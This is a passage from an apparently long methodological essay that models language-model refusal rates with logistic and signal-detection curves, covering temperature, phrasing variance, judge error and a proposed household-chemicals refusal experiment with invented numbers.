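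OLMo-3 does refuse other requests, including 62% of a different set of 100 harmful ones. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that the model responds more to how harmful a request sounds than to the intention behind it. If so, a scale that grades requests by intention while keeping the wording nearly constant would hardly change the model's refusals. The missing threshold is therefore specific to this model and this scale, and it does not show that the model is willing to help with every request.

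### What happened when the temperature rose

Larsen's experiment offers a direct test of the temperature formula, because each request went to each model five times at each of four temperatures. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the five answers did not all receive the same label:

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 9.2 |
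| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 17.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |

The theory predicts that answers disagree more often at higher temperatures. If a model's score for refusing is 2 higher than its score for complying, the chance that five answers are not all the same is less than 1% at a temperature of 0.3, 24% at 0.7 and 47% at 1.

The size of the increase fits less well. If the score gaps are spread evenly around zero, the share of requests with mixed answers should be proportional to the temperature, so it should more than triple between 0.3 and 1. Instead, it rose by a factor of 1.9 for Llama and hardly at all for Qwen3. This may be partly because some of the disagreement had causes other than sampling. The row for temperature zero shows that such disagreement was common.

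Rounding errors explain some of that disagreement. With greedy decoding, Llama gave exactly the same text five times for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 18%. Sampling noise in the labels explains some of it too, because the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1. Qwen 2.5's greedy answers received mixed labels on 81 requests, including nine where the judge labelled identical texts differently. If the judge were equally inconsistent on the other requests, it would account for about 50 of the 81.

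When a model usually refuses a request, a higher temperature should make it comply more often. The four models refused between 78.5% and 92.5% of the time, but their rate of full compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature, 1. Larsen's other figures imply an average of about 7% over the three lower temperatures.

Larsen suggests that answers at a temperature of 1 may be less coherent and fail to engage with the request, which is plausible for small models. If so, the extra noise changes the content of the answer, and the formula for a choice between two fixed options does not cover that.

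Some of the missing compliance could also have been labelled partial. At a high temperature, an answer that would have been complete may pick up a warning or lose a step, and the judge then labels it partial. The share of requests with mixed labels depends on how partial answers are counted. Across all twenty answers, it averages 24.9% when partial is a separate label, 17.8% when partial answers count as compliance, and 11.4% when they count as refusals. These figures combine all the temperatures, so they do not show whether partial answers became more common at temperature 1.

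Judge error is large enough to matter when the rate is this low. On the two models that both judges labelled, the Claude judge labelled 2,915 answers fully compliant and the Llama judge 1,955, but only 1,417 answers got that label from both. Judge error can explain the fall only if the judge makes different mistakes on high-temperature text, for instance because that text is less coherent.

The theory allows compliance to fall as temperature rises when a model strongly refuses most requests and weakly prefers to answer the rest. Suppose it refuses 90 requests with a score gap of 6 and prefers to answer another 10 with a gap of 0.5. With greedy decoding it complies with 10% of the requests. At a temperature of 1 it complies with 6.4%, because sampling noise often reverses the weak preferences but rarely the strong ones. Larsen did find that answers were less stable for requests with more compliance,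 although this is almost unavoidable in models that nearly always refuse.

If there are only two possible answers, this effect can at most halve compliance, because a model still gives its preferred answer at least half the time at any temperature. A fall from about 7% to 3% is slightly more than half, so at least one other cause must have contributed, such as incoherent text, a shift towards partial answers, or the many ways of wording a refusal, which can lower the threshold as the temperature rises. The average compliance rate is not enough to separate these causes. The theory makes a stricter prediction for a single request, which is that raising the temperature should move the compliance rate towards 50%, whether it starts above or below.

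Even a good fit would not have settled the matter if the labels were unreliable. *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not* (Kim, 2026) estimated how often language models stopped giving a coherent account of the conflict in moral dilemmas. Smooth curves explained 93–94% of the variation, but three trained people who labelled 1,500 of the answers agreed barely more than expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.04 to 0.05 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Refusals are easier to recognise than this loss of coherence, and the two judges in Larsen's study had a kappa of 0.62. Still, a smooth refusal curve does not show that the people or models labelling the answers agreed on what a refusal is.

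### Telling harm apart and being willing to refuse

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it has become readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint sound, separates these possibilities. It uses two rates, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $H$, and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, $F$:

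$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well refusals separate the two kinds of requests. The criterion $c$ measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals.

For example, a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones has a $d'$ of 2.1 and a $c$ of −0.2. A second model that refuses 71% and 6% also has a $d'$ of 2.1, but its $c$ is 0.5. The two models distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well, but the second has a higher threshold for refusing.

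These quantities correspond closely to the slope and threshold of a refusal curve. Suppose that all the harmless requests have severity $s_0$, all the harmful ones have severity $s_1$, and the refusal rate is $\Phi(a(s-\tau))$. Then

$$d' = a(s_1-s_0), \qquad c = a\left(\tau - \frac{s_0+s_1}{2}\right)$$

and dividing one by the other gives

$$\tau = \frac{s_0+s_1}{2} + (s_1-s_0)\,\frac{c}{d'}$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is the slope $a$ multiplied by the distance between the two groups. The criterion $c$ depends on both the slope and the threshold $\tau$. If the noise doubles, $a$, $d'$ and $c$ all halve, but $\tau$ does not change. A change in $c$ therefore shows that the threshold has moved only if $d'$ has stayed about the same.

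Overall refusal rates can rank models badly for the same reason. Brkic and colleagues used Youden's J, a simpler measure than $d'$ that subtracts the rate of mistaken refusals from the rate of correct ones. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked only seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's J was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting dual-use requests.

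*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) uses signal detection to study system prompts, the instructions that a developer places before the user's message. Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 prompts of eight kinds, which differed in what the model was supposed to prioritize, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering, or asking for clarification. Each kind came in three levels of detail, from a vague priority to explicit rules with a default for uncertain cases. They gave ten open models the same 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. They gave three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, about 30 requests each.

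The prompts mainly changed the criterion, $c$. Its average fell from 0.55 under the prompts that put answering first to 0.30 under those that put refusing first, and it fell for all 13 models. At a $d'$ of 2.4, close to the average, this drop raises refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. After controlling for model and level of detail, the kind of prompt accounts for 29% of the remaining variation in $c$ but only 8% of that in $d'$.

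More detailed instructions did not make the models detectably more discerning. As the prompts became more explicit, the criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while $d'$ went from 2.36 to 2.35 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance. $d'$ varied much more between models, from 0.98 to 4.08, although the highest value belongs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the three models with few requests. When Gupta and Tanwisuth limited the analysis to the same 28 requests for every model, the values of $d'$ changed but the main effect of the prompts remained.

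Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that input features irrelevant to a request also move the criterion. A refusal threshold is therefore a property of a model in a particular setting, so the 50% point measured under one system prompt may not apply under another.

Sampling also accounts for little of the noise in this analysis. The open models in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study ran at a temperature of zero, so each request had one fixed answer, apart from rounding errors. Their $d'$ was finite because they refused some harmless requests and did not refuse some harmful ones, so a lower temperature could not have improved it.

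Judge errors can look like a change in the model's criterion. Suppose a model refuses 74% of harmful requests and 4% of harmless ones, and the judge mistakes a tenth of the non-refusals for refusals. The measured rates are then 77% and 14%. The criterion seems to fall from 0.55 to 0.19, and $d'$ from 2.4 to 1.8, although the model has not changed. The same errors raise the floor of the refusal curve.

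The judge in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study was Llama 3.1 8B, which was given only the answer and not the request. A person checked 105 of the commercial models' answers and chose the same label as the final automated one in 72 cases. The judge correctly labelled 18 of the 21 answers that the person called refusals. Of the 27 that the person said offered a safe alternative to the request, it labelled only 5 correctly and called 6 refusals. Some of the movement in $c$ between system prompts could come from these errors. They would largely cancel if they were equally common under every prompt, but the prompts also changed how often models offered safe alternatives.

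### A scale with a computed zero

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, avoided hand-graded severity by using physical situations. Their test, FlipAct, is about when to act and contains no harmful requests, but it uses the same curve. Each question describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. If $v$ is how far the room is from normal and $m$ is the change that the tool makes, the evidence for acting is

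$$\Delta U = |v| - |v+m|$$

A very dry room has a $v$ of −2, and a humidifier has an $m$ of 2, so the humidifier brings the room back to normal and $\Delta U$ is 2. In a dangerously wet room, where $v$ is 3, the same humidifier gives a $\Delta U$ of −2. The right answer is "Yes" whenever $\Delta U$ is above zero. Language models estimated what each tool does, but a fixed rule calculated the scores and answers for all 1,880 questions.

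Dong and colleagues fitted $P(\text{Yes}) = \sigma(a(\Delta U-\tau))$ to 44 open models. The slope $a$ generally rose with model size within a family, for example from 0.34 in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 0.58 in the 32-billion-parameter version. Of the 21 models that answered without reasoning and had a well-determined threshold $\tau$, 18 had a positive one, which means that they answered "Yes" too rarely. The threshold did not depend mainly on size, since two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters had thresholds of 2.18 and −1.10.

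The fitted thresholds also confirm the link with signal detection. Across the 21 models, $\tau$ was almost exactly $-0.09 + 3.22\,c/d'$. The formula above predicts this, because −0.09 is the midpoint between the average negative and average positive scores, and 3.22 is the distance between them.

The responses themselves do not follow a smooth curve:

| Evidence for acting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
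|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median rate of "Yes" | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The rate jumps between −1 and 0 and is nearly flat on either side. Models responded to whether a tool pushes in the right direction but hardly at all to how much it helps. A step function predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better in only 3 of the 21 models. If the calculated scores are the payoffs, the near-flatness contradicts responsiveness, the condition that a better payoff must make an action more likely. However, the models may not have registered the size of the benefit, since the questions convey it only through the tool's name and words such as "slightly" and "dangerously". In that case, the calculated scores are the wrong payoffs, and the theory's choice rule may still be right.

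A step also changes what the fitted numbers mean. The slope mostly reflects the height of the step, and the threshold reflects how often the model says "Yes" on the upper side. In 9 of the 21 models, that rate stays below 50%, so the fitted curve crosses 50% at $\tau$ but the data never do. Dong and colleagues therefore trust only the sign and ranking of the thresholds. A curve with a floor near 15%, a ceiling near 50% and a very steep slope would describe the median model better.

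The plateau near one half arises because models consistently accept some helpful actions and reject others with the same score, rather than choosing at random each time. When Dong and colleagues reran nine models with a different seed at a temperature of 0.7, the answers were the same on 93–100% of questions. As with Gondil's levels of harm, most of the apparent noise comes from differences between questions.

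Dong and colleagues found a response bias by rewording the questions. In the original wording, "No" means not acting. They also asked questions such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, where "No" means acting. If $\tau_d$ is the threshold for acting and $b$ is the preference for the word "No", the measured threshold is $\tau_d + b$ in the original wording and $\tau_d - b$ in the reversed wording. A model with measured thresholds of 3.5 and −3.5, respectively, would have a $\tau_d$ of 0 and a $b$ of 3.5, so it would have no reluctance to act.

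Four of the 16 models tested were close to this case, with a preference for "No" of 3 to 4 units and a $\tau_d$ within one unit of zero. Three of these four were from the Qwen3.5 family. The other 12 models were still reluctant to act after the correction.

The remaining threshold may not be a general trait. Dong and colleagues compared FlipAct with four other tests of when to act, most of them about using software tools or asking for missing information. A model's slope on FlipAct predicted its $d'$ on three of the four tests, with correlations of about 0.7. The model's threshold had almost no correlation with $c$ on two tests and a weak one on a third. On the fourth, the correlation was 0.51, but it depended on three models. If $\tau$ measured an underlying caution about acting, it should have predicted $c$ better on these tests.

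### Asking models whether they would refuse

Asking a model whether it would refuse a request is easier than testing whether it does, but the answer is only a stated preference. Gondil compared models' predictions with their behavior by asking each model whether it would refuse a request, then sending the request in a new conversation. The signal detection measure $d'$ shows how well the predictions separate the requests the model later refused from those it answered. A negative criterion $c$ means the model predicted refusal too readily.

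| Model | Correct predictions | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 3.29 | −0.86 |

Llama had the fewest correct predictions despite a high $d'$, because it predicted refusal far more often than it refused. Among requests that it almost always answered, only 68.7% of its predictions were right. The figures do not quite agree, since a $d'$ of 3.29 and a $c$ of −0.86 imply that it wrongly predicted refusal for about 22% of the requests it answered, not 31%. A refusal threshold estimated from Llama's predictions would be too low.

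The bias also changed between versions of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer 3 times, while Sonnet 4.5 wrongly predicted an answer slightly more often than a refusal. Using the gap between predicted and actual refusals in Sonnet 4 to correct Sonnet 4.5's predictions would have made them worse.

Predictions were least accurate near the threshold. Sonnet 4 was wrong about 20.7% of requests at level 4, where refusals were common but not universal, and 9.0% at level 3. Some of this error is unavoidable. If a model refuses one phrasing of a request and answers the other two, a single prediction for all three is right two-thirds of the time. On requests with mixed results, GPT-5.2 was right about that often (66–69%), while the Claude models were right 75–79% of the time. This suggests that the Claude models could foresee some of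 the effects of phrasing, and that part of the variation would be wording variance rather than sampling noise. However, the comparison rests on fewer than 40 such requests for each Claude model.

The results also depend on whether partial refusals, which decline one part of a request and help with another, count as refusals. Gondil's main analysis counts them. If only full refusals count, the accuracy of GPT-5.2's predictions falls from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes, at 79.7%, because Llama seldom refuses in part.

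## An experiment that could show the model wrong

None of the refusal studies described so far varied severity, phrasing and temperature together. An experiment that varied all three could test the theory's account of refusals instead of assuming it. The design below illustrates such an experiment with invented numbers.

A researcher writes seven requests about household chemicals, graded from severity 1 to 7, and phrases each one using the same ten templates, such as a blunt question or a polite one. An open model answers each of the 70 prompts 20 times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.5, 1 and 2), with no tokens excluded from the draw, for a total of 5,600 answers. The researcher counts empty and incoherent answers separately, since high temperatures may produce many of them.

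The researcher also asks for a one-token answer, "refuse" or "comply", to each of the 70 prompts and reads the token probabilities, which give the score gaps directly. These one-token answers cannot refute the temperature formula, because the software applies that formula to every draw. The written answers can test it, because a written refusal can take many forms.

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also measured sampling noise and wording variance, but separately. It measured sampling noise using ten random seeds with a single wording, and wording variance using 30 wordings at a temperature of zero. A single wording gives a poor estimate of sampling noise in refusals, because the noise is largest near the refusal threshold and each wording may have a different threshold. This experiment therefore repeats every wording at every temperature.

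### How phrasing flattens the curve

Suppose each phrasing shifts the score gap by an amount $w$, which is the same at every severity. The shifts follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma_w$. For one phrasing, the refusal rate is

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\beta(s-\tau)+w}{T}\right)$$

A positive $w$ lowers a phrasing's threshold, and a negative $w$ raises it. Averaging the ten curves gives a pooled curve that is flatter than any of them.

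To find the pooled slope, replace the logistic function with a bell-curve formula of almost the same shape:

$$\sigma(x) \approx \Phi(kx), \qquad k = \frac{16\sqrt{3}}{15\pi} \approx 0.588$$

The two never differ by more than about one percentage point. In the bell-curve version, sampling adds a normal disturbance with a variance of $T^2/k^2$ to the score gap. Phrasing adds another, with a variance of $\sigma_w^2$. Independent normal disturbances combine into a single one whose variance is the sum of the two, so the pooled refusal rate is

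$$\Phi\left(\frac{\beta(s-\tau)}{\sqrt{T^2/k^2+\sigma_w^2}}\right) \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\beta(s-\tau)}{\sqrt{T^2+k^2\sigma_w^2}}\right)$$

Since $k^2$ is 0.346, the pooled slope is about

$$a \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{T^2+0.346\,\sigma_w^2}}$$

Statisticians use the same correction for any logistic curve averaged over groups. The biostatistician Mulugeta Gebregziabher gave it in the mailing-list thread *estimation of intercept in binomial glmer*, where another contributor traced the constant to a textbook.

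With $\beta = 1.2$ and $\sigma_w = 1$, the slopes are:

| Temperature | Slope for one phrasing | Pooled slope $a$ | $1/a^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 1.55 | 0.41 |
| 0 | infinite | 2.04 | 0.24 |

Multiplying the slope by the temperature gives 1.2 for a single phrasing at every temperature above zero, but gives 1.15, 1.03 and 0.78 when the phrasings are pooled. A researcher who applied this correction to the pooled data would reject the formula even though it holds for every phrasing.

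### A straight line

Squaring the pooled slope and turning it upside down gives a prediction that is easy to check:

$$\frac{1}{a^2} \approx \frac{T^2}{\beta^2} + \frac{0.346\,\sigma_w^2}{\beta^2}$$

The values of $1/a^2$ should lie on a straight line when plotted against $T^2$. The slope here is 0.69, which equals $1/\beta^2$ and recovers $\beta = 1.2$. Dividing the intercept, 0.24, by the slope and then by 0.346 gives 1, the variance that phrasing adds.

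The intercept measures wording variance because greedy decoding draws no random tokens. At a temperature of zero, each phrasing switches from help to refusal at a single severity. A blunt phrasing might switch at severity 3 and a polite one at severity 5, so the share of phrasings that the model refuses rises gradually. If sampling were the only source of variation, all ten phrasings would switch at the same severity and the pooled slope would be infinite, so a finite slope at temperature zero comes from something other than sampling.

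*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a similar curve to models' decisions to decline factual questions and called the reciprocal of its slope the "policy temperature". The plot shows how much of a quantity like this comes from the sampling temperature. In the example, the total is 0.93 at a sampling temperature of 1, of which sampling contributes 0.69 and phrasing the rest.

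The line is approximate because averaging logistic curves over normal shifts does not produce another logistic curve (Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern, 2016, *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*). For the seven severities here, ordinary logistic fits to the exact pooled rates have slopes of 0.57, 1.03, 1.60 and 2.17. The four points lie very nearly on a line, but that line gives a $\sigma_w$ of about 0.94 instead of 1. With only ten phrasings, the spread of the actual shifts is likely to differ from $\sigma_w$ by more than this 0.06.

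The repeated answers provide a second estimate of wording variance that does not depend on the temperature formula. At severity 4 and a temperature of 1, sampling alone would give the ten phrasings' refusal rates a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. With $\sigma_w = 1$, it would be about 23 points. If this estimate and the one from the line differ by more than chance allows, some part of the model is wrong.

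The second estimate requires several answers to each prompt. Gory and colleagues explain why with an example in which each group gives one yes-or-no answer. The answers look the same whether every group says yes half the time or half the groups always say yes. They also describe a case in which the variance between groups can be estimated from single answers, using a standard logistic model whose other parameters are known. This works because the model's assumed formula ties that variance to the shape of the average curve, so the estimate depends on the formula that the experiment is supposed to test.

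### More answers or more phrasings

For one phrasing at one temperature, the standard error of the threshold is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\tau) = \frac{1}{a\sqrt{n\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers at each severity, $p_s$ is the refusal rate at severity $s$, and $a$ is now that phrasing's own slope. Requests near the threshold carry the most information. Severity 4, where the rate is 50%, contributes 0.25 to the sum, while severities 1 and 7 contribute only 0.03 each. The sum is 0.81, so with a slope of 1.2 and 20 answers at each severity, the standard error is 0.21 severity steps.

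With 200 answers at each severity, it would fall to 0.07. But those answers would only give a more precise threshold for one phrasing, and thresholds vary between phrasings with a standard deviation of $\sigma_w/\beta$, or 0.83 steps. The averaging that Persson and colleagues studied has the same limit, because it approaches the model's mean for one fixed prompt, not its mean across prompts.

If $m$ is the number of phrasings, the standard error of the average threshold is roughly

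$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\beta^2} + \mathrm{SE}(\tau)^2\right)}$$

With 20 answers to one phrasing at each severity, the standard error of the average threshold is 0.86. Collecting 200 answers to that phrasing only reduces it to 0.84, while collecting one answer to each of 20 phrasings reduces it to 0.28. The full design, with ten phrasings and 20 answers to each, reaches 0.27 at a single temperature. If the average threshold were the only goal, it would therefore be better to use nearly all the answers on new phrasings. The full design repeats each phrasing to separate differences between phrasings from sampling noise.

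The best balance depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between answers from the same model to the same prompt made up 10–34% of the variance. If we compared prompts using only one answer each, we could mistake sampling noise for an effect of the prompt.

### Results that would reject the model

The theory predicts the same threshold at every temperature. The experiment uses the same ten phrasings at each temperature, so differences between phrasings cancel when the researcher compares temperatures, leaving mainly sampling error. In the earlier example with three refusal tokens, the threshold falls by 0.9 steps between temperatures of 1 and 2. The standard error on this change would be about 0.14, so the experiment would almost certainly detect a fall of that size.

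A curved plot of $1/a^2$ against $T^2$ would also count against the model. A small error in a shallow slope becomes a large error in $1/a^2$, so the standard error is roughly 0.35 at a temperature of 2 but only 0.04 at 0.5. The fit must therefore give the point at 2 much less weight. A horizontal line would also contradict the theory, because it would mean that temperature has no effect on refusals, as might happen if a separate filter produced them. So would a line with an intercept clearly below zero, because it would require a negative variance.

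A refusal rate that fell as severity rose would contradict the assumption that severity drives the score gap. Suppose the pooled refusal rate fell from 50% at severity 4 to 35% at severity 5. With 200 answers at each level, the sampling error of the difference is about 5 points, so chance would be unlikely to explain the drop. The grader could restore a rising curve by swapping the two requests' grades, but if that were allowed, no pattern of refusals could count against the model. The researcher therefore has to fix the grades before collecting any answers.

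The softmax may still be relevant if the predictions fail. If the threshold moves but the slopes are correct, this suggests that the language model words its refusals in several ways. The researcher could add these wordings to the quantal response model and test it again on new requests. If refusals become less frequent as severity rises, a bad severity scale is the more likely cause. Either result would still contradict the claim that one threshold, one slope and one amount of wording variance describe the language model's refusals at every temperature.

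### Prediction against simpler rivals

Passing these tests would be weak evidence for quantal response if a cruder description predicted new answers equally well. In the bluffing study, a fixed rate beat quantal response for every language model. The natural alternatives here are a constant refusal rate, a step function with one rate below severity 4 and another from 4 upwards, the raw frequency at each severity, and a curve of any shape that never falls as severity increases. This curve smooths the raw frequencies only where they fall.

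The choice of test matters more than the choice of rivals. Suppose the researcher fits each description to a very large number of answers to one phrasing at a temperature of 1, then predicts new answers at the same temperature and at 0.5. The scoring is the same as in the bluffing study, so higher is better:

| Description | New answers at T = 1 | New answers at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit formula | −0.371 | −0.196 |
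| Raw frequencies | −0.371 | −0.242 |
| Any rising curve | −0.371 | −0.242 |
| Step function | −0.446 | −0.326 |
| Constant rate | −0.693 | −0.693 |

The fairest test leaves out all the data from one temperature when fitting the model, then predicts the choice rates at that temperature. The logit formula predicts how much the rates will change, while rivals such as the raw frequencies can only reuse the old rates. At a temperature used for fitting, the raw frequencies would do as well as the formula even if the formula were true, so a tie there is not evidence against it.

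The researcher should also leave whole phrasings out of the fit, because raw frequencies have an advantage when they are tested on the same prompts they were computed from. Dong and colleagues tested a step function and a logistic curve on situations left out of the fit, and the logistic curve had a median advantage of only 0.010 per question. In the constructed example, its advantage is 0.075 at the same temperature, so an advantage as small as theirs would be evidence for a step instead of a smooth curve.

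Raw frequencies need one adjustment. If the model refused all 20 answers to a prompt, the raw prediction for the next is 100%, and a single helpful answer would give that prediction a score of minus infinity. Gondil dealt with a similar problem in signal detection by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the number of trials. Here, the same correction turns 20 refusals out of 20 into 20.5 out of 21, or 97.6%.

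### Floors that look like wording variance

A floor or ceiling on the refusal rate can make the straight-line test unreliable. Suppose all phrasings have the same threshold, so $\sigma_w$ is zero, but a word filter and occasional misreadings keep the refusal rate between 5% and 95%. Ordinary logistic fits have slopes $a$ of 0.52, 0.93, 1.34 and 1.52 at temperatures of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. The plot of $1/a^2$ is slightly curved, but sampling error could easily hide the curve. A line through the points gives a $\sigma_w$ of about 1.1 instead of zero.

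The repeated answers would expose the mistake, because the ten phrasings would have the same refusal rates apart from sampling error. The better remedy is to include the floor and ceiling when fitting the curve. Psychologists had the same problem in vision experiments, where people sometimes blink or press the wrong button. In an example from Wichmann and Hill (2001), *The psychometric function*, a person has answered correctly in every trial with the strongest stimulus until a mistake in the last of 300 trials lowers that success rate from 100% to 98%. The fitted slope then falls from 1.045 to 0.560 if the curve has to reach 100%, but hardly changes, at 1.062, if the ceiling can be slightly lower.

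The effect is so large because a curve that has almost reached 100% gives a mistake almost no probability. The fitting method flattens the whole curve to make the mistake less improbable. In simulations, Wichmann and Hill found that forcing the curve to reach 100% made the slope up to 30% too shallow. Collecting more trials narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value.

They recommend fitting the ceiling but limiting the lapse rate, the share of answers lost to such mistakes, to 6%. The limit is necessary because a lower ceiling and a shallower slope can fit much of the same data. This method was essentially unbiased with 480 trials or more, but 120 were too few for some arrangements of the stimuli. The refusal design supplies 140 answers for each phrasing at one temperature, so estimating a separate floor and ceiling for each phrasing would be unreliable. Pooling the phrasings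 gives 1,400 answers.

The 6% limit suits attentive people but may be wrong for language models. When Reblitz-Richardson altered OLMo-3's internal activity, the effect on refusals matched the effect on the model's judgements of harm until the effect on refusals reached a ceiling of about 0.25. The effect on judgements rose to about 0.66. A low ceiling may therefore be part of how a model handles requests rather than an occasional lapse. The researcher could measure the floor and ceiling separately by using requests from far beyond both ends of the scale, some plainly harmless and some plainly harmful.

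### Rehearsing on simulated answers

Before paying for 5,600 real answers, the researcher can simulate the same number from the formula with a known $\beta$, $\tau$ and $\sigma_w$ and check that the analysis recovers all three. Simulations also show how much misfit to expect by chance. Wichmann and Hill prefer them to the standard statistical tests, which can be inaccurate for small data sets. A fit can also be suspiciously good, for instance because an experimenter has removed points that fit badly.

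Dong and colleagues tested whether errors in their evidence scores could explain why most models seemed reluctant to act. They simulated a model with a known threshold and altered the scores about as often as another language model disagreed with them. With a true threshold of 2.5, the typical estimate was about 2.4. With a true threshold of zero, it was between −0.2 and −0.3, and none of 7,500 simulations gave an estimate of 1 or more. Such errors lowered the estimates, which made models look slightly too willing to act, so they could not have caused the apparent reluctance.

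Recovering the right numbers from simulated data does not show that the model behind the simulation is right. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their bluffing study in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, where they disclose that the index used to estimate λ still contained payoffs from the first release. The index counted the number a player claimed as points won, but the actual game did not. Their simulated players followed the same index, so recovering λ from them could not reveal this error.

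The refusal experiment therefore also needs simulations in which the theory is false. One artificial model could have three ways to refuse, another could have a refusal rate that never falls below 5%, and a third could choose between two lines of reasoning before answering. If the theory passes the analysis as often on data from any of these models as on data from a model that follows the theory, the real experiment could not distinguish that alternative from the theory either. The simulations should also include a judge with realistic error rates.

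### What would remain mixed together

Even if every prediction held, the threshold would still include any constant lean towards refusing, which would leave the line unchanged.

The intercept can also reflect more than wording. If the researcher used several different requests at each severity, errors in grading their severity would spread out the thresholds just as phrasing does, and greedy decoding would not remove that spread either. Giving each request several phrasings would separate the variance between requests from the variance within them. But it would not show whether a request had an unusual threshold because the grader misjudged its severity or because the model weighed its topic unusually heavily.

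Calling the phrasing variance noise assumes that the phrasings mean the same thing. A model that refuses a blunt question about bleach but answers a polite one may be reacting to irrelevant words. Or it may be treating politeness as weak evidence of good intentions, in which case part of $\sigma_w$ is not noise. The researcher who writes the templates decides which differences are irrelevant, and sampling 20 more answers to each prompt would not show whether that decision was right.
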